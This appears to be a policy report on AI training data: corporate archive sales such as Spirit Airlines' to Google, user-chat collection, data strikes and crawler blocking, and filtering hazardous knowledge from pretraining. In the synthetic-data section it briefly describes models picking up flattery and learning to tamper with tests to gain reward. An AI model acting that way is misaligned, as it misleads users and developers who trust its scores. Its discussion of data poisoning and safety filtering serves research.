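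De-identification is particularly difficult here because Google wants to keep the connections between records. Suppose the software replaces a crew scheduler's name with "Employee 48213" everywhere. A model can then connect the emails, chats and scheduling records that show how 48213 dealt with a cancelled flight. But a former colleague who remembers that cancellation can work out who 48213 is, and then read everything else 48213 wrote. Using a new code in each message would protect the scheduler better, but the model could no longer connect the messages. The November court filing describes a process intended to preserve the links, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*.

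In October a consumer privacy ombudsman told the court that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect customers (Law360, *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*). That did not settle the complaint about employees. The same month, 121 members of Congress asked both companies in a letter to leave out of the sale timecards, payroll, training records and any emails or other Microsoft files with information about flight attendants (Office of Rep. Hoyle, 2026). The letter also asked them to exclude voluntary safety reports. Airlines rely on pilots and crew to report their own mistakes, and people might stop doing so if they thought another company could get the reports.

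The revised terms of 9 November met some of these demands. They excluded medical records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents, but the emails and Teams messages stayed in the deal. An independent assessor, whom the union helps to choose, must review the risk that someone could identify employees or passengers from the processed data. Google must keep the data confidential and may not try to identify anyone in it. The union withdrew its objection on condition that the court's order matched these terms, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. Smalley quotes Arjun Bhatnagar, the head of a privacy company, who warned that each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, there is another chance to connect the data points.

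Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji also worried that approval would encourage employers to collect as much data as possible about their workers, in case they could sell it in a bankruptcy. This is unlikely to be a strong motive, because the total price comes to about $57 per employee record for an archive that took 40 years to build, and healthy companies don't usually plan around liquidation. The sale does give employers a reason to keep the records they already have, because those records, like Photobucket's old pictures, have option value.

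### Archives of closed start-ups

Spirit is unusual mainly for its size. Companies that help failed start-ups close down have also begun selling those start-ups' records. One of them, SimpleClosure, opened a service for this, Asset Hub, in April 2026. Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals by October, and 47% of SimpleClosure's deals now include code or data, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting.

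Mercor approaches companies directly. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the AI start-up Warmly announced in June that the software company HubSpot would buy it. Eight days later, Mercor emailed Warmly's founder, Max Greenwald, to ask for the company's internal records. Other data companies made similar requests, and Greenwald turned them all down. The table compares some of the prices.

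| Company | Buyer or intermediary | Records | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines | Google | Messages, documents, code and business data | $10 million |
| Warmly | Mercor | Office chat, code history, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 (refused) |
| Keelan Miskell's crypto start-up | SimpleClosure | Code | About $25,000 |
| The same | SimpleClosure | Files, designs and office chat | Probably about $15,000 |
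| Nearly 100 start-ups | SimpleClosure | Code and workplace data | Over $1 million in total |

The last row comes from Futurism's *Whale Fall*, which quotes SimpleClosure's chief executive speaking in the spring. The figures in that row work out to little more than $10,000 per company. SimpleClosure now expects to return more than $10 million to start-ups by the end of 2026, which would require much larger deals or many more of them.

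Small archives seem to cost more per message than Spirit's. At Spirit's price of 1.7 cents each, $300,000 would buy 18 million messages, far more than a start-up is likely to have. One reason may be that buyers care about quality. Nick Heiner, who leads work on practice environments at the data company Surge AI, says that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chat, email and calendars combined if the conversations are varied and detailed. A price per message is so a rough guide to an archive's value at best, and sellers have few public deals to compare their own with.

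Demand for companies' internal data is growing quickly. Protege, which helps businesses work out whether they can sell such data, had handled at least $100 million of deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million at the same point in 2025. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok chatbot, has discussed buying customer and operational records from failing start-ups, though Constantin describes the talks as informal. Such purchases could be difficult in Europe, because a bankrupt company can't sell personal data rights it never had.

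Most of the sellers have failed or are closing. A company that is still operating has customers who would object to a sale and competitors who might benefit from it, but a founder who is winding up a business mostly wants to recover some money. Futurism asks whether an AI trained on failed companies will learn to fail. For many tasks this shouldn't matter. An engineer at a failing start-up can still fix a login page, and Spirit's staff operated flights every day for decades. It would matter more if a developer wanted to teach a model how to set prices or when to expand.

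### What an agent could learn from an archive

The Chinese report gives an example of what a workplace archive adds to the finished work on the web. Someone files a support ticket about an employee who can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss possible causes in the office chat, someone emails the solution, and the code repository records the change that fixed the problem. Together, these records show how the team got from a vague complaint to a working repair.

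A developer could use such a sequence to train a model to imitate the engineers by predicting what they wrote or did next. Or it could turn the sequence into a practice task by restoring the software to its broken state, giving the model the ticket and checking whether the model's repair works. Surge AI buys archives to build environments for such tasks. The second method lets the model find a better repair than the engineers did, but someone has to rebuild the software and write the check.

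Real records also contain difficulties that an expert inventing a task might not think of. The first person to reply may be wrong, the relevant file may be out of date, and the only person who knows the password may be on holiday. An agent that has practised only on tasks without such problems could struggle with them.

But an archive leaves a lot out. It won't contain the phone call that settled an argument, it usually doesn't show where someone clicked or how long they hesitated, and it may not record whether a decision turned out well. In Spirit's case, de-identification will remove more, and nobody outside the process knows how much useful detail will remain.

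*MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* notes that no company has published a test comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. In a simple test, a developer could spend the same amount on tasks from an archive and tasks from hired experts, train one copy of a model on each set, and compare the two copies on work that neither had seen.

Without such a test, we can still estimate how many good tasks an archive must yield. Commissioned practice tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each. Suppose one costs $1,000, and turning an episode from Spirit's archive into a task costs $500. Google would then need 20,000 good tasks, or one for every 30,000 messages, to bring the total cost down to $1,000 each. That seems achievable for a company that flew planes, sold tickets and wrote its own software, provided that most of the tasks aren't near-copies of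 one another. But if processing an episode cost $1,000 or more, the archive could never be cheaper than hiring experts, and Google would need to believe that real episodes provide better training.

The bids show that Google and Mercor both expected the archive to be useful, and they may have private evidence that it is. But $10 million is a small sum for Google, so it could also have been paying to find out whether the archive is useful.

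### What developers collect from their own users

The largest AI developers can also collect records from their own users without buying them. King and colleagues found that six of these developers appeared to train on users' chats by default in 2025, and some have since extended what they collect. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reported that Google said in July it would train on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out. In August OpenAI announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses.

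AI companies' policies on user data vary. The only chats and coding sessions that Anthropic lists as training data are those that users have allowed it to train on, while OpenAI's and Google's users have to opt out if they don't want to contribute. The default matters because many people never open the settings. Apple handles simpler requests on the user's device and says it uses the data in harder ones only to answer them. Meta uses AI conversations to personalise ads, including some conversations that people have through its smart glasses, but says it doesn't base ads on conversations about topics such as health, politics and religion.

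A company can't train new models on chats it has deleted, so how long it keeps them limits their later use. Some services offer temporary chats that they do not use for training, and Meta is introducing an "Incognito Chat" that stores nothing after answering. Deleting an ordinary chat protects the user less if the developer has already trained a model on it, because the model keeps what it learned.

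Business customers usually get stronger promises. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, it told customers that its models would not learn from their use of the product. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, argues that the company itself still learns from that use. OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, combined data to improve its products, and in 2026 it published a study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted by task and job title. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software and has an interest in alarming these customers. The argument is still relevant to what developers buy, because a developer that knows which tasks accountants bring to its chatbot, and how often, knows which practice tasks to commission next.

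Chats with AI models contain far more text than workplace archives. On the assumptions above, OpenAI's models were already generating at least three times as much text every day in early 2024 as Spirit's messages contain. Users add valuable information to this text when they correct a mistake, ask for another version or paste in an error message that the model's code produced, because the developer can learn from these reactions whether an answer worked.

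A chat shows only the part of a job that someone brought to the chatbot. If a manager asks for a draft budget and then spends three days arguing about it with colleagues, the developer sees the draft but not the argument. A record of the apps and websites people use would fill in some of what is missing, if they agreed to let a developer train on it. Developers would then have less reason to buy a defunct company's archive.

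### Paying people to record themselves

Developers could also pay people for new recordings. Forethought imagines a project in which 1,000 people record themselves for four months, producing roughly 650,000 hours of recordings. If each person did their normal job and received an extra $5 an hour (an invented figure) for being recorded, the project would cost about $3.3 million, a third of what Google paid for Spirit's archive. AI companies including OpenAI have paid video creators $1 to $4 a minute for existing, unpublished footage. At those rates, the recordings would cost $39 million to $156 million.

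Recordings would include the clicks and hesitations that emails lack, and a developer could choose to record the jobs it had the least data on. People who recorded themselves would know what they were selling and could refuse, but their colleagues and customers might not know about the recording or be able to refuse. A nurse who records a shift also records patients, and a salesperson's screen shows other people's messages. This is the data externality from the economic models, because one person is paid for information about many. A developer could blur faces and remove names, but it would run into the same trade-off that Google did with Employee 48213.

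Even at the higher rates, a large recording project would cost less than much of what developers already pay for, and well under 1% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026. Getting the employer's permission is probably harder than getting the money, because the recording would reveal the business's methods as well as the worker's.

### What a fall in advertising prices would change

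If personal data became much less valuable for advertising, records could become cheaper to buy, brokers could weaken, and free websites where people write could lose income. I expect that none of these would change much of what AI developers buy, and that only the last would matter much for the supply of training data.

Cheaper records would save developers very little. The profiles that advertisers buy already cost almost nothing, and developers mostly ignore them. The prices of workplace archives depend on what developers hope to teach their models, not on what advertisers would pay to reach the employees. If archive prices had also fallen by half, Google would have saved $5 million on Spirit Airlines' archive. If AI developers were the buyers in all of Protege's $100 million of deals, they would have saved $50 million, about 0.5% of the estimated $10 billion they spent on data in 2025.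 They might buy a few more archives with the savings, but they would have no reason to stop hiring experts.

A lower resale price would hurt brokers that sell consumer profiles, and some might close. This would affect few AI developers, because other companies find training data for them. SimpleClosure, Protege and Mercor earn money from demand for AI, not from advertisers. The brokers on California's registry that sell to AI developers include financial data companies such as Moody's, which don't depend on lists of new parents. A struggling consumer broker would also have more reason to offer its files to AI developers, and if it went bankrupt, it could auction them, as Spirit did.

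The third effect could be larger. Much of the text on the web exists because ads paid for websites' servers and moderators. A fall in the value of tracking visitors would harm such sites, but a fall in the resale price of old lists wouldn't. When Google's researchers disabled third-party cookies, websites' ad revenue fell by 52%. A forum that lost half of its income might charge for membership, cut back on moderation or close, and fewer people would then write there.

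A lot of professional writing can disappear when it loses the advertising that funds it, as happened at American newspapers. Chavez cites figures showing that their ad revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022. Almost 3,000 newspapers shut down, and about two-thirds of newspaper journalists' jobs disappeared. He blames publishers for handing their advertising to Google. But readers and classified ads were also moving online at the time, so we can't infer from these figures what cheaper personal data alone would do.

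Losing new text hurts an AI developer less than it hurts readers, because the developer keeps the old text and can pay for the new text it most wants. Google's licence for Reddit posts costs about $60 million a year, which is about 0.3% of OpenAI's expected research computing bill for 2026. A developer could afford several licences of that size if the alternative was losing the forums. It would be less likely to rescue thousands of small forums, such as a message board for people who restore old tractors. Some knowledge might then never reach the web, and no single developer would have enough reason to pay for it.

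Chatbots threaten question-and-answer sites more directly than cheap data does. A programmer who gets a working answer from a chatbot doesn't need to post the question publicly, so nobody else answers it and no web archive saves the exchange. This happens no matter how much advertisers pay. The company that runs the chatbot still has the question and may be able to train on it. Developers with many users can therefore replace some of the missing public text with chats, but a university or small developer that relies on Common Crawl cannot.

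A fall in advertising income could also affect AI by reducing developers' budgets. Meta had revenue of about $182 billion in the first nine months of 2026, most of it from advertising, and it uses some of this to develop AI. A 10% drop in revenue would have been about $18 billion, which is nearly as much as OpenAI's expected research computing bill for the whole year and hundreds of times the possible saving on workplace archives. But such a drop would require a fall in the value of the data Meta itself uses, and Meta's revenue per user has been rising.

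## Whether a general shortage of data would make AI safer

The last claim in the chain is that AI would advance more slowly, or more safely, if developers had less to train on. A general shortage, meaning too little training data of every kind, could slow the improvement of models and leave more time for safety research. It could also give the people who supply the data some say in what developers do. Most people who recommend withholding data want this second benefit.

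### The case for withholding data

Technology companies depend on data the public produces. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the influence this gives the public "data leverage" and describes three ways to use it. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data, for example by playing music they dislike to confuse a recommendation system. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they prefer. The aims include better privacy, less biased systems and a share of the profits.

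Only a data strike makes data scarcer. Contributing data to a competitor speeds the competitor up, and because the first data a company gets helps it most, a small group can help a start-up more by contributing data than it could hurt a large company by striking. Poisoning can work with very little data, but it makes a model worse for everyone who relies on it. If the company finds and deletes the false data, poisoning has the same effect as a strike.

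Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the gains go to whoever has the capital to exploit it. They fear that AI will speed this up until a few companies, or only one, control most of the wealth and information. They argue that any winner of such a race would have had to set safety aside. They propose that journalists, researchers, online communities and others pool their data and appoint representatives to negotiate with developers over payment, reporting and permitted uses.

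They also point out that auditors need information a model wasn't trained on. If a group of hospitals kept its case notes out of all training data, it could use them to test whether a medical model can diagnose unfamiliar patients or only recalls published cases. This benefit doesn't require anyone to slow AI development.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect bargaining to improve AI, because people supply better data when they share in the gains. They don't propose to slow AI. A data union could increase the supply of data, as it can in the model by Galperti and colleagues.

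The argument that a data shortage would slow AI down therefore rests mainly on scaling laws, under which a model trained on less data performs worse. The shortage would have this effect only if someone could keep data scarce.

### Data compared with chips

Governments looking for a way to control AI development have paid more attention to computing chips than to data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why, using four properties that make an input to AI easier to govern. It rates chips and data on each as follows.

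| Property | Question | Chips | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Can outsiders tell who has it? | High | Low |
| Excludability | Can its holder keep others from using it? | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | Can a regulator measure it? | High | Medium |
| Supply concentration | Do a few companies control the supply? | High | Low |

A supercomputer for training AI contains tens of thousands of chips and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only ASML makes. By contrast, the 22 trillion tokens used to pretrain K2-Horizon's models would fit on about five large hard drives, assuming four characters per token. Any number of developers can also train on the same text, while a chip can do only so much work at once.

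Restricting information has gone badly before. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to limit access to RSA, an encryption method. They also worry that these restrictions mostly bind people who obey the law.

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, accept much of this, including that data is easy to copy and hide and that models can increasingly generate it. But they argue that scarce data creates "natural control points", and propose ways to use them. For instance, owners could plant markers in their data that would reveal unauthorised use, and governments could require data sellers to check who their customers are.

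Their argument is stronger for some kinds of data than for others, and a single rating for "data" hides the difference. A hospital can withhold its records and an expert can decline to write a practice task, but nobody can take back the web pages already in Common Crawl. The market for practice tasks is also fairly concentrated, since about five companies account for nearly all of AI labs' estimated spending on data.

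Controls on chips and controls on data can also complement each other. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that computing records can show that a large training run took place, but not which data it used. Rules based on computing power alone can also miss a small model that gets dangerous results from very specific data. The paper argues that governments should decide what data developers may use and for what purposes, which is a different goal from making all data scarce.

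### Websites that block crawlers

Websites have made the largest attempt so far to withhold data. A site can publish a file, robots.txt, that lists the parts of the site that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should stay out of, though compliance is voluntary. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow these files, and many sites began to block it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply text to three widely used training collections. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Many more sites, accounting for 45% to 55% of the tokens, object in their terms of service, but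 most crawlers ignore these terms.

The figures overstate the shortage for any one developer, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one crawler. On the largest sites in one of the collections, OpenAI faced restrictions on 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic on 13.3% and Meta on 4.1%.

The restrictions have since spread, but most of the web remains open. In September 2025, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that GPTBot was blocked by 10.6% of the million most visited websites and 25.2% of the top thousand. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) checked 569 start-ups' websites in October 2026 and found that 82.1% did not mention any AI crawler. Start-ups usually want chatbots to have information about them, so they have less reason than newspapers to block crawlers.

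Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Text from a site that blocks training crawlers can still end up in the training data, for example if a chatbot fetches a page to answer someone's question and the developer later trains on the conversation.

### What models lose when websites opt out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how losing the sites that block AI crawlers affects models. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, in line with the 7% to 11% that Longpre and colleagues had forecast for a different collection by April 2025. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full collection and one on the reduced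 version. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%, so the missing sites made no noticeable difference.

Next, they removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4% of the tokens. The average score was 42.6%. Scores did not drop even on questions about recent or political events, where news should help most.

A publisher that blocks every crawler withholds much less than it might think, because other websites republish its material. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* page. After the researchers removed the sites that had opted out, the share was still 0.267%.

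The model trained on the reduced collection did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims designed to fool it. Medical publishers' sites had fewer substitutes, and adding their pages back late in training improved medical knowledge in a further experiment.

Both main models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment tested the loss of particular sources rather than a general shortage of text. A developer that had run out of text could suffer more. The experiment also covered only small models.

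### Simulated strikes

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against systems that recommend films. Such a system learns from everyone's ratings which films tend to appeal to the same people, then uses your own ratings to choose films for you. The researchers deleted the ratings of randomly chosen users and measured how much of the benefit of personalised recommendations disappeared.

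| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Strikers (30% of users) | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Benefit lost across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the larger dataset, the strike mostly hurt the strikers, who got generic recommendations because the system no longer had data on their tastes. Recommendations for everyone else were barely affected. It would have taken a strike by 77% of users to hurt the others as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller dataset.

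This is discouraging for anyone planning a strike against a language model. A chatbot can answer a question about tax law without knowing anything about the person asking, so strikers would lose little themselves, and the strike's force would depend on its small effect on everyone else. By the original and corrected scaling laws, if the owners of 30% of Chinchilla's training text had withheld it, the model's loss would have been only 0.01 to 0.02 higher, and a model 1.5 to 2 times as large would have made up the difference. Because the larger model would have trained on less text, training would have needed only 4% to 37% more computing power, although the model would have cost more to run afterwards.

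A data strike does more damage when the strikers have something in common. When half of the women in the film data went on strike, recommendations for the other women got worse by about four times as much as those for men. People with unusual knowledge may have similar power over a language model, because fewer others can supply what they withhold.

Leaving the service was much more effective than withholding data. The researchers counted the films the system showed people that they liked, as a share of the most it could have shown. A strike by 30% of users reduced this share from 77.4% to 76.7%, while a boycott reduced it to 53.9%, mainly because the system could no longer show the boycotters any films. AI developers also need customers, so cancelled subscriptions would probably worry them more than deleted chats.

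### Collective agreements and EU law

Trade unions have won some protection from AI, though mostly over how employers use it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) says the agreement that ended the American screenwriters' strike of 2023 bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Actors won rules requiring consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the screenwriters' agreement did not settle whether studios may train models on writers' work. The journalists at *Le Monde* won a share of the licensing income, which gives them a reason to want more deals.

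Groups that are not trade unions also face a legal obstacle. If thousands of freelance photographers agree on a minimum price for training data, a competition authority may treat them as a cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want regulators to declare such groups lawful, which they consider the most basic requirement of their proposal.

European law gives individuals stronger rights. Under the GDPR, people can object to how a company uses their personal data or ask it to delete the data, and Galperti and colleagues note that a company should determine the intended use when it collects the data. This is a problem for a forum owner who collected posts in 2015, years before anyone wanted them for a chatbot. How much these rules restrict training depends on how strictly regulators apply them.

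Deletion requests are a weak form of strike. They arrive one at a time, and each removes too little text to make a measurable difference to a large model. They also don't affect models already trained on the data, although a regulator can order a company to delete those too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them. A rule that regularly led to such orders would make developers much more careful about whose data they used.

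The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This might help people decide whether to object, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data.

### Who gains from a shortage

A shortage that starts now hurts newcomers more than companies that already have the data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens FineWeb-Edu gathered before 2024 came from pages now closed to Common Crawl, but anyone with an old copy still has the text. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* let in OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking others. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected.

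A smaller number of developers might be easier to regulate and might race each other less. But Vincent, Prewitt and Li hope to prevent such concentration, and a data shortage without collective bargaining could make it worse. Longpre and colleagues add that the restrictions affect academic and non-commercial researchers. If university researchers lose access to data that the big developers keep, independent checks on those developers' models become harder.

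The text that remains available may also be worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Highly rated outlets' share of the tokens in FineWeb, a larger collection of web text, fell from 0.46% in a 2020 edition to 0.26% in a 2025 edition. But overall quality did not collapse, and the share of FineWeb that counted as educational grew from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

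If public text gets harder to obtain, developers have more reason to collect data in private. Vincent, Prewitt and Li warn of models built only on what companies can "scrape/glean/surveil". Office messages like those Google bought from Spirit Airlines reveal much more about people than most public web pages. Public web pages never contained this kind of record, so that purchase can't be blamed on robots.txt. But a general shortage would make chats, screen recordings and workplace archives more valuable.

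Developers could also rely more on practice tasks and text written by models. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data can cause "value drift" and new biases. If a chatbot slightly flatters its users and its developer trains the next model on its conversations, the next model may pick up the habit. If the model that grades its answers also gives flattering answers higher scores, training will strengthen the habit. Practice tasks carry a similar risk. A model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests, and a developer who looked only at the scores would think the model was getting better at programming.

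The experiments on model collapse give this worry some support, but they measured how well models predicted text, so they don't show whether values drift in the same way. Thakur and Hausenloy also see an opportunity, because developers can write synthetic data to reinforce the values they want. The web has few examples of an assistant admitting a serious mistake, but a developer could generate thousands. Human text doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because it contains plenty of lies and threats. Synthetic data could make a model more or less trustworthy, depending on how well the developer checks it. A shortage would tempt developers to use more of it than they can check.

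### How large a shortage would have to be

Present blocking is far too limited to stop a developer from building a large dataset. If Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens is right, about 93% of them would have to disappear to prevent a developer from assembling the 22 trillion used for K2-Horizon. At the low end of the estimate, 100 trillion, the share would be 78%. A leading developer may want considerably more than 22 trillion tokens, but it could also add images, video and its own users' chats.

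A smaller shortage would make datasets reach the size of the available stock sooner. The table shows how much sooner, assuming datasets keep growing by a factor of 2.7 a year.

| Share of text withdrawn | Datasets reach the limit sooner by |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1 month |
| 33% | 5 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 2 years and 4 months |

Even then, progress would not stop, because developers could still get more out of the same text or build larger models. Larger models need more chips, so scarce data would make control over chips more effective. It would also push developers to improve models by adding computing power, which Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect to make harms harder to predict.

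A shortage would substantially slow a leading developer only if the developer also lost the data it already holds, which would probably require a legal duty to delete its copies and retrain its models. The shortage would also have to affect its main competitors, or customers would switch to them. It would have to cover post-training data too, much of which developers now buy.

Higher data prices alone probably wouldn't make AI safer. AI labs spent an estimated $10 billion on data in 2025. If that had doubled and five companies had split the increase equally, each would have paid $2 billion more, about a tenth of what OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026. A refusal by people with rare skills would be harder to get around. If most of the engineers who know how to restart a particular kind of power station declined to write practice tasks for a model, its developer could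 not quickly train other engineers to replace them. The model would have to learn that skill later, but the developer could keep improving it at everything else.

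## Withholding dangerous data from models

A general shortage of data would affect everything a model can do, but much of the danger may come from a few skills. Targeted scarcity means deliberately withholding data that would teach those skills. For example, a developer might leave out research on what makes a virus spread more easily but keep the rest of biology.

Withholding dangerous data avoids several problems with a general shortage of training data. Dangerous material is a small part of the web, so a developer can remove it without making the model much worse. The developer also has little to fear from competitors that keep it, because a customer who wants help with contracts won't care whether a chatbot knows about biological weapons. Some of the material comes from experiments that few laboratories can do, which makes it harder to replace with synthetic data and easier to control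 than most text.

Withholding dangerous data could lose much of its benefit if even one widely available model had the dangerous skill, whereas a general data shortage could slow AI a little even if some developers escaped it.

### Filtering documents before training

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most detailed public test of withholding dangerous data. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because developers can't monitor how people use these models or recall them after release.

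In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each. They checked more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside writing about biological threats and related research. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stage that used more carefully chosen text. Their weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless, so only 5.0% of that stage's documents were removed.

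The researchers tested the models with WMDP, a public set of questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The answers themselves are not dangerous, but someone who knows them probably also knows dangerous things. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

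| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related questions, harder version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so on the harder version the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject. On the multiple-choice version they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The weakly filtered model's higher average could be due to chance or to the harmless science documents the researchers substituted for the documents they removed.

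Fan and colleagues' model lost a similar share of its training text to websites' opt-outs with no noticeable effect, so what the missing 8% contains matters much more than its size. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models were hard to retrain on the missing subject. After 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, they still scored below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One of those safeguards failed even when the further training used only ordinary encyclopedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, says the team does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good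 data.

Anthropic tried the same idea on a wider range of subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used an AI classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, prose and programming showed no significant loss.

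A drop of three points is modest, and the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. Dangerous text also proved hard to recognise in the experiment. The classifier that did best on documents written for testing needed too much compute to run on everything, so the researchers tried using it to check what a less compute-intensive one had flagged. The resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

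### Filtering words instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole pages. If a page about hydroponic farming contains one sentence about food poisoning, removing the page wastes useful text, while keeping it leaves the sentence in. The models tested, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology and everything else.

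On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead raised that fraction to about 1/30. By comparison, at most 37% more computing power would have made up for losing a random 30% of Chinchilla's training text, although that figure measures performance on all text rather than on one subject.

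The model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and none that the researchers could detect in other subjects. Filtering had more effect on larger models, because without it, larger models learn more medicine. This trend is encouraging, but leading models are far larger than any in the experiment.

Filtering a subject out of the training data may leave a model unable to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The best token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with whole documents removed refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

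Some developers already filter dangerous data from their training sets, but they publish little about it. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data of an open-weight model. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told the magazine that companies keep such details secret because of competition and copyright risks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much these filters remove or how well they work.

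Researchers are also looking for ways to keep dangerous knowledge available to people who need it. Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM, which confines such knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of leading models. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead describes a model trained to use hazardous knowledge only when the company running it adds a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The paper acknowledges that keeping the knowledge in the model is a risk if this control fails. The control also requires a company to stay in charge of the model, so it is a poor fit for open-weight models.

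### Biological models without virus data

Some AI models learn from the sequences of proteins or genes instead of text. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new proteins, and developers usually release their weights openly. The developers of the protein model ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), both models performed poorly on virus-related tasks as a result.

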